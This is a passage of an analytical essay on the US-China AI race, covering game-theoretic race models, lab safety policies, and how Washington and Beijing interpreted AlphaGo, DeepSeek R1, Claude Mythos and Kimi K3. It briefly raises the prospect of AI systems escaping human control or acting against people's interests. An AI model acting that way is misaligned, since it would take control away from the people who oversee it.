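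In the United States, companies are building the most advanced AI systems, and a president's promise of restraint may not seem to cover them. But foreign observers may not distinguish between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore read a company's boast about building superintelligence as a statement of national policy and weigh it against any promise from the White House.

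### Resilience and the Rideout strategy

Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, combines restraint, which affects a rival's beliefs about intentions, with resilience, which affects what either side could achieve by attacking. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Each would also protect itself by dispersing and hardening data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing the public for disruption. Mazarr regards this self-protection as the most important element, partly because he thinks accidents and attacks by small groups are a more realistic danger than sudden domination by a superpower.

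*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, takes a similar position. It advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever country gets there first, and to leave leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. It is not designed to win the race or to slow it down.

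In Powell's terms, a country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough faces a smaller fall than the one to 10%, so it has less reason to attack out of fear. It doesn't have to trust the rival to get this benefit. But there may be little time to develop countermeasures, and a defence that works against today's AI may fail against next year's.

Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable because a state can be deterred from racing only if it can be sabotaged. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might oppose the strictest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside them. A supporter of Rideout would want concrete, guards and the best security available.

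Jervis's question about how to tell offence from defence also applies to data centres. Thick walls protect a data centre from attack, but they would also protect a government that meant to build superintelligence alone and use it. If two rival countries hardened their data centres at about the same pace, each might accept the other's walls as defensive. But if the country ahead in AI hardened its data centres first and also published less about its models, the other could reasonably wonder whether it was running out of time to act.

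## When a lead is read as a safety margin or a reason to accelerate

An estimate that the United States is six months ahead of China in AI can lead American officials to opposite conclusions. One official may treat the lead as a safety margin, reasoning that developers could use some of those months for testing and safeguards and still finish first. Another may think six months is far too little and want developers to go faster.

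### Conditions for spending a lead

A leading country can safely give up only as much of its lead as it is sure it has. In July 2026, for example, Kimi K3's measured lag was 4.4 months, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 5.3. A four-month pause would have left the United States ahead if the lag was 5.3 months and behind if it was 2.8. The same uncertainty gives a nervous government a reason to extend its lead until even the lowest estimate looks safe.

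A leader whose lead is growing gives up less by being cautious, because it can win back the time later. A shrinking lead can lead a government either to rush to restore it or to use it for testing before it disappears. A pause may also reduce the lead by less than the length of the pause. Suppose half of a follower's progress comes from distilling the leader's models. If the leader released nothing new for six months, the follower might catch up by only three months.

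The risk of theft weakens the case for acceleration. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their models. If he is right, a faster American programme would also give attackers better models. Securing the models might then preserve more of the lead than faster training would add.

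How a government reads its lead probably depends most on how much it would lose by coming second. If the winner could dominate everyone else for good, even a small risk of being overtaken might be unacceptable. If the loser only had to wait a few months for similar tools, the leader would have room to be careful. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) points out that the benefits of advanced AI and the harm from accidents and misuse would both build up over years. A country that came second but handled accidents better could later pull ahead. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, so they make it plausible that coming second would be tolerable, but they don't establish how likely that is.

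### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, and calculates how cautious the leader can be without losing. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

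A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. With enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result is simple:

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.8, the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, which would be worth about 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the follower would race. When the leader's safety is 0.6, both choices are worth 0.3 to the follower, so it has no reason to race.

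If enmity rises to 1, the same lead supports a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Two officials can therefore agree about the size of a lead but disagree about how much caution it allows, because one fears the rival more. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials who think losing to a rival is unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

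The formula uses the lead over the nearest rival, which may be domestic. In June 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index, or about three weeks of progress. A national lead of several months gives neither company much of a margin unless they slow down together. Enmity between the companies may be lower than between Washington and Beijing, which would reduce the danger. More teams also make the race more dangerous if every team's capability is public. With enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

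### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

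In this model, a team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has to choose one level of safety for every situation. Cutting safety would help only if the race were close, but would add risk in every race the team won. When two teams know they are close, each sees that a small cut would decide the race, and they undercut each other until little safety is left. When they know they are far apart, the leader can be careful. But small gaps are more common than large ones, and the leader's average safety across all races is lower than what uninformed teams would choose.

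The second row shows that partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge. A weak team that knows only its own weakness will gamble, even if its rival is weaker still.

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

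An example with invented numbers shows why. Two equal rivals have enmity of 1 and safety of 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, to each. One of them considers cutting its safety to 0.4. The race would then be worth about 0.40 to it if the cut raised its chance of winning to 99%, but only 0.22 if the cut raised that chance to 55%, so it would gain from the cut only in the first case.

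Information about a rival's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect is stronger in very decisive races. In less decisive races the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer.

Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. A lead of a few weeks might decide the race if AI systems could rapidly design better successors, but it would matter very little if armed forces take years to put each model to use. A government that expects slow military adoption should therefore welcome published comparisons like CAISI's test of Kimi K3, while one that expects sudden self-improvement has some reason to worry about them.

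Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Races are more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, because trailing teams take more risks and each team is tempted to rely on the other's caution. Six months of careful testing in California would not prevent an accident with a model built less carefully elsewhere.

Extending the lead doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, so a longer lead postpones the danger. Between bitter rivals, however, a wider gap raises the risk of disaster, because a follower that is far behind and fears defeat may think it has little to lose by using the technology anyway.

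### RAND's two-country game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the decision to one choice. Two countries each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and one of them is certain to succeed. The game has four quantities:

- A is the value of getting AGI first.
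- B is the value of getting it second.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first against one that accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

A country that expects its rival to stay at the baseline pace gains by accelerating if

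(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the value of the better chance of coming first. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so the left side is 24. The outcome then depends on whether the shared cost is below or above 24:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
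|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for it, 26 for the other | 54 for it, 6 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. A promise to hold back would be hard to trust, because either country could gain by breaking it.

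With a shared cost of 30, the two countries are in a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating and 6 by holding back, so mutual acceleration is stable too. A country should hold back only if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. If the shared cost were 48, a 50% chance would be enough. A speech or leaked memo that raises doubts about one side's restraint could therefore start a race that neither side wants.

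The value of second place can change the game as much as the danger can. If B rises from 20 to 70 while the cost stays at 10, the left side of the formula falls to 9 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. A country that prepared to cope with a rival's AGI would have less reason to race.

Reducing the danger can leave countries worse off by giving them more reason to race. If better safety research cut the shared loss from 30 to 10, two countries that were already racing would gain 20 each. But two that had been holding back would now be tempted to race, and would end up with 50 each instead of 60.

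The game has no leader, since both countries start with the same chance of winning. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that one country would win 80% of the time if both chose the same pace. Its chance would rise to 95% if it alone accelerated and fall to 55% if only the follower did. With the same prizes and a shared cost of 15, the leader would gain 12 by accelerating, which is less than the cost, so it would rather hold back. The follower would gain 20, so it would accelerate, and the leader would then have to do the same. If the lead were so large that accelerating improved the follower's chance by only 10 percentage points, the follower would gain just 8, and both would hold back. A leader may therefore be tempted to be cautious while its lead is still too small to make caution safe.

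Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about every value in the game, but real governments disagree, most of all about c. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, so most did not. A government can arrive at almost any policy by choosing its estimate of the danger.

### When cooperation lasts

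In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. If neither does, which happens with probability p in a given round, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress: C if both stay at the baseline pace, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

The countries can then punish cheating. In one arrangement, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Restraint lasts if

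c + (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B) + p × (F − D)

The left side is what a country loses when restraint ends, and the right side is what it gains from a one-round head start. Take the earlier numbers with a shared cost of 10, and let C be 5, D be 3 and F be 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 5, so restraint lasts. If the chance is 50%, the left side is 12 and the right side is 13.5, so restraint fails. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 45%.

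An agreement might therefore hold while AGI looks distant and collapse when it looks close. A jump in test scores could cause that collapse by convincing governments that AGI is close, even if it were no nearer than before. If both sides knew which round would be the last, each would expect the other to cheat in it, since nobody could punish cheating afterward. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

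Punishment also requires each side to notice when the other accelerates, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. Permanent punishment would be a poor rule for AI because test scores are uncertain and one wrong reading could start a permanent race. A rule that allowed time to check and to return to restraint would be more forgiving, but it would also deter cheating less.

### Acceleration in American policy

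The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the United States create "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. In the RAND game, this proposal makes sense if A is far larger than B and acceleration greatly improves the chance of coming first. President Trump has since put the first assumption more bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the winner took everything, a six-month lead would be too valuable to risk losing by being cautious.

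The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model. The United States started it because it feared a German bomb, but Germany was much further from building one than the Americans had believed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep saying there is a race. In a coordination game, such talk is harmful because it makes each side less confident that the other will show restraint.

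The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" that might slow American companies. But the plan also endorses open-weight models, which would shorten the American lead because rivals can use them too. The decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is also hard to reconcile with trying to stay as far ahead as possible. Rendall and colleagues take that decision as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

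The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about adoption. It sets a 30-day deadline for putting new frontier models to use, which implies that a lead loses value quickly and that the military must turn it into strength before rivals have similar models. A country could follow this policy without training its next model any faster.

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to combine the two readings of a lead. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely now so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead, for example by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

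Rendall and colleagues reply that for this plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the present administration would. A government that has spent years racing may find it hard to slow down. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

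### Slowing down alone or together

AI companies face the same choice. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also reported that outside testing before a release typically lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but thinks competition does too, because companies still release models with problems they could have found.

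In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for developing more dangerous models. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This rule makes the lead an explicit safety margin, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. But two companies that were level would both carry on under it, even if each thought its own safeguards were inadequate. Such a rule is most likely to permit a pause when one company is far ahead, while the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model is greatest when the race is close.

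In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to match it.

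Amodei's position is compatible with Anthropic's February policy. A company that won't pause alone for fear of being overtaken can still want everyone to slow down together, since nobody would then have to give up a lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this, because a company near the front is harder to overtake when its rivals are moving slowly. Evaluators can start work without competitors' consent, but a joint slowdown requires competitors to agree and to be able to check that the others comply. American companies that agreed among themselves could still be overtaken by Chinese ones, which is why the third step matters.

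### Whether faster progress could be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She is mainly concerned with war caused by misjudgement, rather than with who wins. She compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

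Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis, estimating, for example, the economic backlash from sanctions, the domestic consequences of a blockade, or the chance that a conflict would escalate through proxies. If several governments and companies ran their own simulations with shared methods, rivals might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She does not want one country to rush ahead in secret. Her argument assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, and she suggests tracking compute and energy use to get this information.

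She acknowledges that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for her argument, because the same competition that speeds up development also gives states more reason to hide it. She also thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so even a much faster race could leave a decade of the uncertainty she fears, while partly capable systems keep changing the balance.

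Rendall and colleagues cite Kreps's suggestion that AGI could reduce misperception, but they oppose racing to build it. A race would encourage secrecy, they argue, and take time and money away from making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It would also speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. An AI adviser could inherit the biases of the state that built it, and an adversary might manipulate it. Two governments running separate simulations could then become more confident in opposite conclusions.

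They also warn that people could lose control of the AI altogether, a danger Kreps's argument mostly leaves out. A faster race might shorten the period in which states misjudge each other, but it might also leave developers less time to learn how to control what they build. Kreps's case is therefore weaker if competition makes AI systems less reliable.

Rendall and colleagues would start with joint research on AI safety, which they think could succeed even if limits on AI development failed. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. In the RAND game, such research could lower the shared cost and so tempt both countries to accelerate. The research would still be worthwhile if they were going to race anyway. The leading country could also share its safety methods without giving away the model that keeps it ahead.

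## How Washington, Beijing and other governments have read AI advances

American and Chinese officials have reacted to each other's AI since at least 2016, often drawing opposite lessons from the same release. Much of what they said and did is public, but most of their internal estimates are not.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world. Chinese broadcasters dropped plans to show the Ke Jie match live, reportedly on official orders.

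Washington saw AlphaGo mostly as a success for Google. Some Chinese military researchers treated Google as an extension of American state power, and they had some grounds for doing so. In April 2017, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, and Google worked on it. But thousands of Google employees protested, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. A Chinese analyst who knew about the contract but ignored the protest would have overestimated how quickly American AI could reach American forces.

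In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came out two months after the Go champion Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, but officials had started work on it before the match. The White House had also published an AI research strategy the previous October. AlphaGo was therefore at most one cause of the plan. People often call AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. They caused a similar shock, but AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas the rocket that launched Sputnik was also a missile.

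### DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, shares in American chip companies fell sharply, because investors had assumed that a model this good needed far more chips. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In February, Xi Jinping included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Within weeks of the release, more than 20 state-owned industrial companies had begun building R1 into their operations, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of Remler's *Red Lines* with a critical preface.

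Americans disagreed about what R1 meant for export controls. Some concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up without the best chips. Others pointed out that Liang had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo rather than money, which suggested that the controls were holding him back. The Pentagon later reported in its annual study of the Chinese military that smuggling had likely brought American semiconductors to companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei, for projects that might have military uses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). If so, R1 was weaker evidence of Chinese efficiency than it had seemed, and part of the problem with the controls was how officials enforced them.

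In December 2025, the Pentagon warned that American chips were helping the Chinese military. That same month, the White House approved the sale of H200 chips to China.

China's armed forces were seeking DeepSeek's models before the stock market reacted to the company in January 2025. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, found requests for the models among military procurement documents from 2023 and 2024. An American official who first considered DeepSeek's military importance in January 2025 was therefore at least a month behind the Chinese buyers, although a request to install a language model doesn't show that anyone put it to good use.

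### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, tested Mythos even though the Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use. The test is better evidence of how American officials rated the model than a speech would be, because the agency had an institutional reason to avoid Anthropic.

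The NSA breaks into foreign networks and also protects American ones, so outsiders can't infer much from its test of Mythos about which job it wanted the model for. An analyst in Beijing could see that America's main electronic spying agency was testing a model that Chinese engineers could not get. If American defenders used it to repair their own systems first, the same flaws might stay open in China.

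By September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, had published an article that named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find flaws and "weaponize" them. According to The Korea Times, he warned that certain nations and groups could now carry out complex hacking tasks. He was also worried about "hostile forces" using deepfakes to spread political rumours on a massive scale, and about threats to China's political system and ideology.

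A minister with Chen's responsibilities can see an American AI advance as dangerous even if it does nothing for American forces. A better text or video generator barely affects a naval battle, but a ruling party that fears losing control of public opinion may see it as a weapon. American analysts who look only for military reactions could miss this concern, or mistake Beijing's efforts to control information within China for preparation for war.

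### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusations

In July 2026, American officials first argued about Kimi K3 in terms of who was ahead. By September, when the FBI and other agencies made accusations of distillation, the argument was about how the Chinese developers had got so close. This change was convenient for Washington. If Chinese models are strong because they copy, officials can keep saying that America leads while asking for tighter controls.

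Some of the accusation is probably true, since several American companies have separately described such campaigns. It is less clear how much of Chinese laboratories' progress distillation explains. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the campaigns were serious and that the government should prevent them, but that distillation can improve a model only up to a point. Chinese laboratories also publish methods that American researchers recognise as real innovations. Moonshot, for example, designed a way of handling very long texts that needs much less memory.

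Copying for military purposes is a more specific worry. In July, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence. Lizzi Lee, the analyst who called the September allegations contested, also thought they pointed to a change in American policy. Washington had spent years controlling the chips used for frontier AI and was now discovering that the models' answers could transfer technology too.

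Beijing replied that the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". The magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* gives a fuller version of this view in its preface to the Huxiu translation, written for Chinese readers. It argues that American power rests partly on software, payment systems and satellite navigation that the whole world uses and Washington can cut off, as it did when it restricted Russia's use of some American software after the invasion of Ukraine. In the magazine's view, cheap Chinese models threaten that arrangement, and the military and economic dangers in Remler's report are arguments for the familiar policy of holding China down.

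The translation's headline describes a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts. But Remler had written that the leading Chinese models were still behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He stressed how capable the Chinese models were because he wanted Washington to act, and a Chinese editor could present the same passages as proof of success. Think tanks that write alarming reports for Congress may forget that people in Beijing also read them.

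Washington followed the accusations with more controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced rules on remote access to advanced chips, to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they are barred from importing. Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering whether to make American businesses disclose their use of Chinese models.

Two committees of the House of Representatives went further that month. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story, summarises their report on how the Chinese military uses commercial AI. Procurement records show the military seeking servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, and asking for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, the closed networks on which hackers practise. People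 linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, but the committees did not learn what they talked about. The records also cover writing up medical notes, one of many non-combat uses that an army of two million people has for a language model.

### What American agencies have put in writing

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment, published in March, uses information up to March 14, too early to cover Mythos or Kimi K3. Its section on AI is about a page long. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They don't estimate the gap between the two countries or mention AGI. Their evidence of China's effort is mainly about adoption, which China is promoting at home and abroad with its talent,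 data, government money and foreign partnerships.

The 2030 date comes from China's 2017 plan. The agencies had also used it a year earlier, in an assessment that Dawn reported in March 2025. The plan describes a position that China wants to reach, while "displace" is the agencies' word. The difference may matter little in practice if only one country can lead, but the agencies' wording still turns an old planning target into a statement about China's intentions towards the United States.

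In the same pages, American intelligence agencies write that America's lead is driving other powers to build competing AI industries. This is half of a security dilemma, but the agencies use that term only a few pages later, when they warn that safer and more capable American satellites will pose "a security dilemma to U.S. competitors" and will probably push them towards new weapons and more aggressive strategies. The agencies evidently understand that rivals can see a defensive improvement as a threat, but in the AI section they present the reaction only as a challenge to America's lead.

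Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, devotes one sentence to the remark about China and more to two other concerns: keeping people in control of machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests, and the danger of adopting AI at scale. Those risks would exist without China, and an AI race could make them worse.

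The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military is longer and slower to appear. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, dates the latest edition he found, the 25th, to 23 December 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon judged in it that Chinese progress on language and reasoning models had "narrowed the performance gap" with the American leaders. That assessment described 2024, and by the time Congress could read it, R1 was eleven months old and several newer models had replaced it.

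The Pentagon was more cautious about what the Chinese military can do with AI. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes a list of investments in drones, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. But the Pentagon's analysts thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need to fight the way its doctrine describes, and was studying the war in Ukraine for ideas. Together, the two judgements suggest that Chinese models were catching up faster than Chinese forces were.

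The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, published its annual report on 18 November 2026. It found that the Chinese military was trying to get Nvidia's chips for AI weapons because it considered the Chinese alternatives worse. Syria's state news agency, SANA, described the findings in *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*. During 2026 Chinese forces had practised using crewed and uncrewed systems together, AI that recognises targets and assigns them to weapons, and decision support for commanders. China had also shown a drone that can launch and coordinate swarms of smaller ones.

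That is stronger evidence than a benchmark, because it concerns armed forces using AI. But exercises can be staged, and the commission also lists weaknesses. Chinese researchers complain that they lack realistic and varied data for training uncrewed systems to recognise objects, and hope to learn from Russian drones in Ukraine. China still can't make the most advanced processors, memory or chipmaking equipment. Its military's need for a rival's chips is less of a problem if it can get them, and Ta Nea cites a Reuters investigation that found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion using restricted Nvidia chips.

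Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the commission published its 705-page report days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The commission argued that earlier summits had not made Beijing less determined to weaken the United States. Its evidence on the Nvidia chips came partly from CSET, which had studied procurement documents. An official who saw both the commission's findings and CSET's could mistake them for independent sources, though they rest partly on the same documents.

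### Chinese writing on "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, informatisation gave them networks and data, and intelligentisation (*zhinenghua*) adds AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was approaching and that the Chinese military still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries.

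The Pentagon considers "system destruction warfare" to be China's main theory of how to fight. The aim is to paralyse an opponent by hitting the command posts, sensors and communications that hold its forces together. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps to find the weak points. A Chinese planner who thinks in these terms has less reason to care which country has the best general model. He wants to know whether his software can find the few links that an American fleet can't do without, and whether American software can find the equivalent links in Chinese forces.

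CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles that officers, defence engineers and academics published in Chinese between 2020 and 2022. The writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many also feared that the Chinese military was behind in developing and fielding it. Such articles could come from an ambitious government or a frightened one, and the writers seem to have felt both ambition and fear. They may also have been asking for money, like the Soviet tank marshal whom Marshall described.

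Another of China's motives for buying decision software has little to do with American progress in AI. Probasco and colleagues write that Chinese leaders don't fully trust their officers' judgement and hope that AI will make up for it. Few of those officers have any experience of war. If this distrust is an important reason for buying the software, China would keep buying it even if American AI stopped improving.

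Qi Haotian, a civilian scholar who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that China and the United States each read the other's new systems as pressure and spend more in response. The two could therefore "win the race but lose security". Qi considers this worse than a security dilemma, because each side also wants to use the new technology to change the situation in its own favour. This is unusually frank for a Chinese academic writing about his own country. It also weakens the case for reassurance, because a promise not to attack would not satisfy a rival who wants to gain ground.

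Qi sees the greatest danger at the nuclear level. If AI helps the stronger side find the weaker side's hidden weapons, the stronger side may be tempted to strike, and the weaker side may feel it must use its weapons or lose them. As Fearon argued, it is doubtful that AI could find these weapons. But China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so a Chinese strategist has more reason to worry about this possibility than an American one.

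He also proposes a narrow kind of hotline for establishing whether a strange event involving AI is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. Each side would quickly send a few facts: when the event happened, which sector it affected, how sure the sender is about who did it, any signs of faking, and what the sender is doing to contain it. The proposal is modest enough to be practical, but it would do nothing about the slower problem of each side overestimating the other's forces.

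Qi wrote in English for a website that explains Chinese and American views to each other, and he presumably chose arguments that would appeal to foreign readers. Official practice partly supports his account. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. Neither government slowed its military programmes as a result.

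### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Speeches and journal articles show what officers would like. Procurement documents show what somebody was ready to pay for. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published between January 2023 and December 2024. They picked them out of a larger set with keywords and a language model, had the model translate them, and read a large part of them by hand, checking the original Chinese. (The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, so an American AI helped to assess the Chinese military's interest in AI.)

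The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The military was asking for AI in all of these:

- Many requests were for finding American ships and submarines, or for countering American satellites.
- One was for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
- Others were for making and detecting deepfakes, and for recognising people by their faces or the way they walk.
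- In cyber defence, one request described a system that would lure intruders into decoys, study them and trace them back to their source.
- Another was for testing encryption methods, apparently including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. The researchers suspect an interest in reading old intercepted messages.

Several requests were for software that would collect news, social media and business data from around the world and predict unrest, political tension or the course of an event. Such software would resemble the KGB's VRYAN program but be much better designed and have far more data, though it would still have few great-power crises to learn from. Probasco and colleagues point out that if Chinese commanders come to depend on such systems, the United States will have to consider how the systems interpret its signals. A president who moves a carrier to show resolve while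 making soothing statements can't be sure which the software will weigh more heavily.

Most of the contracts were small, and many had to be finished within three to six months. The study found no requests for major weapons. It interprets this pattern as a sign that the military was experimenting widely, with low expectations of each project, and trying to attract companies outside the traditional arms industry. A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examines 2,857 award notices from the same two years, which name 1,560 organisations that had won contracts. It found that newer commercial suppliers won 764 of the contracts, more than either of its other two categories of supplier. In Horowitz's terms, this looks like a military working on its adoption capacity. However, many requests excluded companies less than three years old, which is at odds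 with seeking the newest technology.

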